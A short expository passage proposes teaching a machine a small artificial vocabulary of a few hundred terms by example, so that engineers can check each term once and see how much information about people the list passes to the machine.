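A small artificial vocabulary might be a compromise. Engineers could teach a machine a few hundred terms by example, using instruments and measurements for "temperature" or "crystal" and hand-labelled cases for any human convention the work required. The experiment with Alice and Bob suggests that a machine can learn to use such labels, although that model had read human text first. The examples for each term would be open to the same doubts as any other examples, and the engineers would have to settle those doubts by testing unusual cases. But they would do this once per term rather than once per task, and they could read the list to see how much information about people it gave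 the machine.
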